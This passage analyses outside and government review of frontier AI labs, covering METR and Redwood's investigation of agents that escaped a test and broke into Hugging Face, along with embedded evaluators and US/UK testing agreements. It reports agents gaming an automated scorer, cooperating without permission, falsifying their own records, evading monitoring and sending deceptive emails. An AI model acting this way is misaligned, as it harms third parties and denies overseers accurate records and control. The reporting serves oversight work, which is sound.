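METR judged the redactions justified on balance. They were fairly small, and Anthropic marked each one in the public text. They covered topics such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ across generations. METR agreed that all of them concerned either misuse or commercial secrets, and thought publishing the material would have brought little benefit or done harm.

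Only two of the redacted items mattered to METR's conclusions: details of the difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and estimates of how much more "effective compute" had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. At METR's suggestion, the public report mentions that Anthropic shared this information. But METR couldn't directly verify the compute estimates, so readers still rely on Anthropic for their accuracy.

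METR agreed that the risk was very low, though it thought Anthropic was overconfident in places. For instance, the model might recognise a test without writing that it had. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the final version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Anthropic fixed many of the problems between the two versions, so the finished documents show only part of the review's effect. A confidentiality agreement gave Anthropic the right to check METR's text before publication, but Anthropic made no changes to it.

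METR was checking an argument that Anthropic had written. This takes much less time than assessing the risk from scratch, but a reviewer who starts from the company's list of dangers may overlook one that the company missed. The arrangement has stayed much the same. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR could draw on answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version.

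### Two accounts of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. In its first posts on the incident, OpenAI (2026) promised that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, would assess the agents' behaviour and publish their findings and the terms of their engagement. On August 26 OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood published a joint one. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives their lengths as 37 and 91 pages respectively.

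OpenAI had free access to its own records and staff, and its advisers included the security company CrowdStrike. According to METR and Redwood Research's joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the outside team was two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. The report describes their access in detail. They spent six days at OpenAI and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI had withdrawn even from its own researchers.

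OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. After the team pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI twice invited it back and supplied more. The team ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. To check how much was missing, the team picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. It estimated that it had a bit over 90% of the relevant activity. Any reviewer who works from records selected by a company should try a similar check.

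The scope was much narrower than the access. OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13 and to seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The Decoder reports that METR had earlier recommended a wider inquiry that would trace misbehaviour to its origins in training and assess whether the developer's fixes would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months. The August investigation did not cover either subject, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

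The two accounts agree on most of the main facts. In both, the same internal research model drove the attack, the released model GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, and tasks the agents couldn't solve led them to cheat and cooperate without permission. The accounts differ somewhat on motive. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says a primary driver was the agents' attempts to look up solutions online. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

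OpenAI also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer, so this is mostly a difference of emphasis. The difference still matters to an overseer, because an agent that studies how cheating is detected is a problem for every later test, not just the one whose answers it steals.

The outside report added that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in contact with one another took part in the attack. It also described the agents' attempts to falsify their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, though all the cases the team found were small trials. The report quoted the agents' reasoning at length, while OpenAI's technical report quotes essentially none of it, according to *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*. OpenAI's accompanying blog post does quote some.

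Only OpenAI's report covers the company's own failures. OpenAI missed several warning signs in the weeks before the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An internal team had seen some of the agents' unauthorised communication in late May, but the people who led the security response in early July didn't know how significant it was. After Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected, according to Forlini. Three days later, it found out that its own agents were responsible. METR and Redwood checked none of this and hadn't seen OpenAI's report before it came out.

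METR is frank about a weakness in its own report. Three people couldn't read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and one of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent's action was plainly malicious. The team caught that error but expects it missed others.

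### How much assurance a review gives

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish quick reviews from deep inspections. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general.

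An AAL-2 audit must use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or at AAL-4, the level at which an auditor could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter.

METR's review of the pilot sabotage report fits AAL-1 because it relied heavily on Anthropic's answers. The Hugging Face investigation is harder to place, but AAL-1 still seems right overall. Although the investigation's raw transcripts are the sort of evidence needed for AAL-2, OpenAI selected the data and most of the company was out of scope.

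METR ran an exercise between those two that came closer to AAL-2. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information than earlier reviewers had. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started running without permission on a small scale, but could not have made such an operation hard to shut down. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

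The levels are a good idea, although some of the proposal's many authors have a conflict of interest. They work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI companies, and these organisations would have more work if developers adopted the levels.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with roughly the access of an employee. Sam Altman pledged on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same. At the end of the month, both companies joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement to hire external auditors. The White House set deadlines for this in December.

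OpenAI had tried a small version of the idea that summer. Between July 21 and August 11, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let an agent take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary.

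Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for the work and that the two firms already run a joint business group. Accenture therefore doesn't meet the standard proposed by a group of evaluators, who argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

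In October Anthropic made a much stronger arrangement with METR. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's publications. METR is the only evaluator at the highest of three levels. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but can still publish without approval. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

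*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on November 16. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but it can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. Goodfire will study the insides of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to oversight.

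Apollo's terms include a sensible rule for what OpenAI's employees say in conversation. Apollo may publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

| Review | Outside staff | What the company may remove | What reviewers may say about the cuts |
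|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's pilot report, 2025 | A small team | Confidential information | Whether they were justified |
| METR and Redwood on Hugging Face, 2026 | Three people, six days on site | Any non-public information | Whether they affected the conclusions |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, 2026 | Two people, three weeks | Sensitive information | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
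| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | What kind they were and whether they were justified |
| Apollo inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people, four months | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | How they affect the conclusions |

thezvi welcomes OpenAI's agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and doesn't mention the pledge. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers it fired, says that before he left he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access,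 although Altman had already promised far more.

A small team can review only so much, even with full access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", though he would still rather have the six than have no such reviewers. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but Krell points out that those examiners work in teams and draw on decades of established procedure.

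### If the company can end the access

All these arrangements are voluntary, so a company that dislikes a review can narrow the next one or refuse it. A commenter under the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that the Hugging Face investigation therefore "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". OpenAI set the scope, could redact any non-public information, supplied the computing credits, which METR estimated were worth about $400,000, and would decide whether to invite the same people again.

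METR concedes part of this. The team knew a harsh report might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and it says this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and limited the team to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, down from over 100 in METR's private report. METR still stands by its substantive claims, and says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes a cut.

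Those claims, including that 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack, were embarrassing enough to suggest that the company didn't control the findings. OpenAI also gave the team more data when it asked, which the company could easily have refused to do if it wanted to hide something. The objection is much stronger about scope, because honest answers to seven questions leave any others unanswered.

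Publicly naming an evaluator gives it some leverage, because outsiders will notice if the company ends the arrangement and may suspect bad news. For this to work, the evaluator has to be free to say that its access ended and why. A contract can guarantee that freedom. It can also set a minimum term so that one unwelcome report doesn't end the relationship, but the company can still decline to renew.

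The same commenter wanted AI companies to give investigators the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes, and suggested that legislation should require this if companies won't do it voluntarily. A law requiring audits would take away a company's choice of whether to be reviewed, though companies would still argue about what the audits should cover and what they could keep secret.

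Employees also need protection. The three researchers OpenAI fired had been closely involved with the METR report on Hugging Face, according to thezvi, so the next employee an evaluator wants to interview may well be wary.

### Sharing findings with rivals

Other developers can often do more with a finding than the public can, because they have the staff to fix the same weakness in their own models. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats, and capabilities of concern in frontier models. The members then were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the agreement left out xAI and every Chinese developer. Outsiders can't see what the members exchange, which makes it hard to judge how well the agreement works.

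OpenAI and Anthropic went further that summer and ran their own alignment tests on each other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Both published their results in August 2025. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were noticeably more willing than Claude to cooperate with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's o3 did as well as Anthropic's own models or better. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more and made more mistakes.

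A rival makes a good tester in some ways, since it has the expertise and no wish to flatter a competitor's product. But each company knows the other is writing a report about its models, which may make both more polite. The tests came after release, so they couldn't have delayed a launch. Rivals can also withdraw access. In late July, before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms of service, though it said it would still allow access for safety tests.

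Companies also worry about competition law, because Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union restrict agreements between competitors. Telling a rival how to fix a dangerous flaw is unlikely to cause legal trouble, but the same conversation could drift into launch dates, prices or research plans, which rivals could use to compete less hard.

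Cybersecurity offers a helpful precedent. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and Congress exempted it the following year. That exemption might cover a new way past a chatbot's filters, but it much less clearly covers a finding that a model deceives its testers. In December 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, leaving company lawyers with less guidance.

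The legal risk is greater when companies agree to hold back a product. Balesni's proposed agreement to avoid models with unreadable reasoning might be excellent for safety, but a competition authority could see it as rivals agreeing to limit what they sell. Companies would be wise to ask the authorities before making such an agreement. Companies can share test results and descriptions of flaws with much less risk if lawyers define the permitted subjects in advance and a body like the Forum removes commercial details.

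An evaluator that works inside several companies could also spread safety lessons among them, but CNA reports that companies fear evaluators will carry proprietary information to rivals. METR now has people at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If they found a flaw at one company that the other probably shared, strict confidentiality terms could prevent them from warning the other company. Contracts should therefore specify which safety findings an evaluator may pass on and how quickly.

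## Making an agreement with a government tester and carrying out the tests

Government testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, which private reviewers like METR generally can't. But like METR, they can't demand a model. No federal law requires American companies to hand over unreleased models, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also relies on voluntary agreements. Before testing starts, the company and the tester therefore negotiate what the tester will see, how it will protect that material, and whom it may tell.

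### The legal forms

OpenAI and Anthropic started in August 2024 with the loosest form of agreement, a memorandum of understanding (MOU) with the U.S. AI Safety Institute. An MOU is a written statement of how two parties will cooperate, and usually neither can sue if the other stops. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each MOU set up a framework for the institute to get access to the company's major new models before and after release. The agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes.

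The texts of these MOUs and of the versions that replaced them don't seem to be public. Outsiders know the terms only from press releases and officials' remarks, so they can't tell who may publish a result or whether the company can veto publication. The British government did publish the broader memorandums it signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but these aren't legally binding and mention work with UK AISI only in general terms.

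A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is a contract under a US statute between a federal laboratory and an outside party. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but it can't pay its partner. A CRADA binds both sides more firmly than a memorandum of understanding, although either can usually end it by giving notice.

NIST's AI centre signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes open-source software for secure computing across organisations. NIST's *Announcement* describes joint research on evaluations that protect privacy. Suppose the centre has secret chemistry questions and a developer has a secret model. Someone has to put the questions into the model, so normally one side has to trust the other with its secret. This kind of software is meant to produce the score without showing either side the other's material. If it worked for the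 largest models, the two sides would have much less to negotiate. But it's still research, and the CRADA doesn't give the centre access to any developer's model.

The newest form is the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order leaves most of the terms to a document that the White House has not published.

All three forms of agreement must account for the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone, including a rival, request federal records. One exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from a company. In 2019 the Supreme Court made this exemption easier to claim by ruling that information qualifies if its owner normally keeps it private, at least where the government has promised to do the same. A promise of confidentiality in an MOU is therefore useful even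 if the rest of the MOU isn't binding. Agencies also generally have to warn a company before they release its confidential material, and a federal employee who leaks a trade secret can be prosecuted.

This exemption fits test results less well, because it covers information the government got from the company. If government scientists discover that a model can plan a cyberattack, they have arguably produced that information, not obtained it. The CRADA statute covers this gap by letting the laboratory withhold results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential had they come from the company. A developer's lawyers might prefer a CRADA because it allows results to be withheld, which an overseer might dislike.

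| | MOU | CRADA | Framework under Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What binds the parties | Usually only the general law on secrets | A contract that either side can usually end | Unpublished terms; the order itself creates no enforceable rights |
| Protection for company secrets | FOIA exemption and penalties for leaks | The same, plus up to five years for joint results | The same, plus classification and nondisclosure rules |
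| Who may publish | Unknown, because the texts aren't public | Usually both, after a check for confidential material | No stated right or duty to publish |

### What the American testers get

On May 5, 2026, the US centre, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the 2024 partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier lab was now taking part, though the announcement didn't mention Meta.

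The agreements allow joint research and tests of models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. With full safeguards, refusals would hide much of the information a model can provide.

A model without its safeguards is also the most dangerous version to test. In a set of evaluations in 2026, UK AISI gave two models internet access and switched off important cyber safeguards, and the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol two. UK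 AISI traced all 19 to a few connected behaviours and began building tighter network controls and live monitoring. A developer should ask about such controls before it hands over a model, because anyone the model attacks will probably blame the developer.

The American agreements also support testing in classified settings. Test questions drawn from secret knowledge of a weapons programme would also be secret, so officials can't type them into a company's ordinary chatbot. The company has to make the model available on computers approved for classified work, and most of its engineers may lack the clearance to read the results.

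Much of the specialist knowledge comes through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce. The US institute set it up in November 2024 with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. NIST is good at measurement but has few weapons experts, while the Energy Department's laboratories have many. Through the taskforce, evaluators from across government can join a test and give feedback. This improves the tests but also lets more people see the developer's model, so an agreement with NIST should name the agencies that may take part and hold them all to the same confidentiality rules.

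By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Outsiders have seen reports on only a few of those models, so they can't tell how thorough the other tests were, what the results were, or whether any developer changed its plans.

### From access to a fix

The best public record of what happens in these tests comes from CAISI's 2025 work with OpenAI and Anthropic, done in partnership with UK AISI. NIST points to blog posts in which both companies describe the resulting security improvements.

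OpenAI's September 2025 post covers ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, and later tested the released version. It found two previously unknown security flaws. Other protections at first seemed to make the flaws harmless, but CAISI's staff found a way past those protections. An attacker could then take over the computer the agent was using during that session and impersonate the user on any website where they had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

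One day is very fast for fixing a flaw this serious, and OpenAI could do it because it runs the product on its own servers. The case also shows why early access helps even if testers find nothing before the launch, since these testers already knew the system when they came back to attack the public version. But users were exposed until the flaw was fixed, and a longer test before release might have prevented that.

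In May 2025, UK AISI began looking for ways around the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and internal guidance on what the safeguards should block. UK AISI sent back more than a dozen detailed reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI made engineering fixes, changed how it enforced its policies, or retrained its filters. It then had the testers try again, since a filter that stops one attack may miss a slight variation on it.

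Anthropic gave both governments' testers successive versions of the filters that guard its Claude models against dangerous requests. The testers found several kinds of weakness, one serious enough that Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguard system instead of patching it. Anthropic didn't report how long the repairs took. It did report that testers found more when they had deeper access and could work through several rounds, which is a good reason not to limit a government to one week with a finished model.

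These accounts are encouraging, but they come from companies that chose which findings to describe. Neither company listed the flaws it had decided not to fix, and no outsider has confirmed that each repair held. A better record would give the dates of every serious report and its fix, and the result of a retest by the same government team. It could do this without explaining how any attack worked.

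### The voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409

The June 2026 order sets up a voluntary review. Section 3(c) of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

The order required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to design a process within 60 days. Under this process, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides, using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.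 The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before release to the partners, not release to the public. A developer might give a model to the government on June 1, to electricity companies on July 1, and to the public in September. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer five and still comply with the order. The order doesn't require the government to finish its tests in that time, or the developer to wait if the tests run over.

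An earlier draft gave the government 90 days. Trump rejected it because he thought it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The shorter window leaves less time for the rounds of attack and repair that worked well in 2025. That might be enough time to find a serious flaw in a model, but hardly enough for banks and hospitals to patch all the software the model can break into.

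The administration had finished the framework by August 3, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day it reviewed the document with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Nolan reports that those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The document was still secret on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

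Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from anonymous sources. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a covered model has to be closed, state of the art and a national security risk, but that the framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. Several officials from different parts of the government will take part in each review. During the review the model has to stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees will have limited access.

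Nolan takes the limit on employees to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, the limit could be the most useful rule in the framework. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face that summer were running inside the company, and much of the attack involved a model that OpenAI had never released. A review that covered only public release would have come too late. But a month without its newest model would slow a company that uses it to write its own code, so the company might be tempted to submit the model late or not at all.

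Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. Under earlier plans, they would have submitted unfinished versions. Results from a nearly finished model are more likely to apply to what customers will use. But by then the company has probably set a launch date, and a serious problem will be expensive to fix.

The framework leaves out open-weight models and reportedly states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This is odd on safety grounds, because a developer can't recall an open-weight model if testers later find a danger. The government's limited leverage over some developers seems a likelier explanation. A source told Axios that the process relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying that the framework was never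 the right tool for Chinese models like Kimi K3. American companies with open-weight models are unsure whether they can take part, and some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

Keeping the benchmark questions secret makes sense, as with DualChem's, especially since attackers might learn from them what to look for. There is much less reason to hide how the review works or what qualifies a company as a trusted partner. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. It wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, and federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the evaluations. These centres take no money from AI developers and already have secure facilities. An extra check would use up some of the 30 days, but NSA officials can make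 testing mistakes like anyone else, and nobody outside the process can currently catch them.

### The US and UK testers compared

UK AISI has far more money than its American counterpart, though published estimates of the gap differ. The Associated Press put the US centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts UK AISI's funding at "almost six times" the US centre's.

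The two figures are closer than they look. The first compares the US centre's regular funding of $10 million with the British budget and puts it at one-eighth. Transformer adds half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years, which brings the US centre's 2026 funding to about $15 million, or roughly one-sixth of the British budget. Both figures imply that UK AISI gets between $80 million and $90 million a year. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as the US centre.

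Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered, but none that CAISI discovered. This suggests that UK AISI was finding more, but it isn't a fair measure of the two teams' work. UK AISI puts a lot of effort into breaking safeguards, which reveals flaws that a company can list and fix. CAISI's findings might have been classified, or might have been about what a model can do. The flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent show that its staff can find serious problems, and Transformer describes them as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

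Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can order a company to do anything, but UK AISI seems to have more influence within its own government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. CAISI had only a minor part in the two biggest American decisions about frontier models in 2026, even though testing such models is its job.

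The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that a House committee considered in late June 2026, would give the American centre a basis in law and raise its funding to $20 million. Lawmakers discussed larger sums, but a budget rule kept them from going higher. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. More money would help with staff and computing, but officials could still make the important decisions without involving the centre.

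### Washington asks to go first

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico broke the story on September 24, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model".

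Anthropic had already held back one model, Claude Mythos 5.1. At the start of September it released the model only to a group of American organisations, and said it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that month that the institute didn't have the model. Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had it, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

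It is less clear what OpenAI did. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* notes that, according to De Zoete's letter, UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. That doesn't contradict the official's account of the policy, because the Americans may have tested Astra first. On September 22, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took Politico's report to mean that the British testers wouldn't get these three models either, but neither company had confirmed this when the article came out.

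The American argument has some force. If a model can find flaws in the software that runs power stations, a government has good reason to want its own power stations patched before more people get the model, even if those people work for an ally. But making the British wait also has serious drawbacks. Judging by the 2026 system cards, the White House was delaying the tester that had found the most problems. Testing also takes longer when one government has to wait for the other to finish. If the Americans used their full 30 days, the British might get a model just as its developer was ready to launch it. The two governments tested ChatGPT Agent in the same period in 2025 and have agreed to share research and testing, so they could work in parallel again.

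On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the policy and that developers could again give UK AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays the report, to which neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had responded. That month Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain has the better-funded institute, but American companies and the US government can cut off its access.

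### What developers gain and what they fear

The most practical benefit for a developer is that skilled testers find its mistakes before an attacker does. OpenAI would have had to pay a security firm a lot for the work CAISI did on ChatGPT Agent, and it couldn't have bought the government's classified knowledge at all. Microsoft similarly argues in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that government expertise, combined with its own experience, will help it anticipate national security risks and build public trust.

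A company that wants to sell to banks and hospitals benefits from public trust, and customers have more reason to believe a safety claim if a government has tested it. But customers can easily read too much into "tested by the government", because CAISI has no power to stop a model's release, even if it tests the model thoroughly and finds it alarming. A developer deserves credit for a government test only if it says what the testers examined and what the developer changed as a result.

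Developers also worry about leaks. A government that holds details of several companies' most advanced models is an obvious target for foreign spies, and the Congressional Research Service lists this among the order's risks. The Service also expects officials to ask more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and the company's own attack tests, and the answers would be very valuable to a rival. Companies can reduce the risk by keeping the model on their own secure servers and giving testers access there, though this won't work for tests that have to take place on classified systems.

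A delay can cost a company much more than the tests do. New models arrive every few weeks, so a month's wait may mean launching behind a competitor. The administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in 2026 and then approved it, though no law required the company to get approval. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the June order "voluntary in form" and notes that it sets up a substantial review process. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls the result a "de facto licensing regime". He is right that a company can feel unable to refuse a request even when it legally could. But OpenAI had no published criteria to meet and no way to appeal, and a real licensing system would at least have provided both.

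The fear of political use is the hardest to answer because of what happened to Anthropic in June 2026. On June 12, days after the release of Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department's export control bureau told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bureau had apparently heard from another company that foreign adversaries could bypass the models' limits on finding software flaws. Anthropic took the models offline. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

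Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to drop limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal judge ruled that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of power. The Brennan Center reports that the June restriction raised questions about whether the dispute had played a part. The administration's allies denied that it had, and no public evidence settles the matter.

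The known facts don't show that Anthropic suffered for letting the government test its models. The warning apparently came from another company, not from a government test, and the bureau used its power over exports, which it would have had even if Anthropic had never signed an MOU. Section 3(c) of the June order wouldn't have helped Anthropic, because it says only that the order's section on frontier models doesn't authorise licensing, and it leaves every other federal power as it was.

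The episode is better evidence that cooperating with testers gives a company little protection. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations had little effect on the decision to restrict it. CAISI's director held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, after the restriction was in place. Companies would have more reason to cooperate if officials had to consult CAISI's results before restricting a model and explain any disagreement with them to the company.

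A developer can't get that rule from an MOU with NIST, because NIST has no authority over the rest of the government. The developer can still ask for a written list of the purposes for which officials may use test results, a ban on passing the results to departments that buy from the developer, and a deadline for the testers' report. These terms would be hard to enforce, but an official who broke them would have to explain why.

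Any larger change will have to come from Congress or the White House. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier models so that the public can see and question the agency's work. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force has until early February 2027 to recommend how the government should oversee AI. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that the force is considering ways for officials to check companies' safety claims independently. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said in October that the government wasn't "just going to sit around and wait" for companies to report on their own work.

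## What government testers may tell the public

Government testers in the US and Britain have published reports on the models they examine. In June 2026, White House officials reportedly told the US centre to stop publishing. UK AISI still publishes reports, often on models from the same American companies, which makes it easier to judge what the US government gains from secrecy.

### What the US centre used to publish

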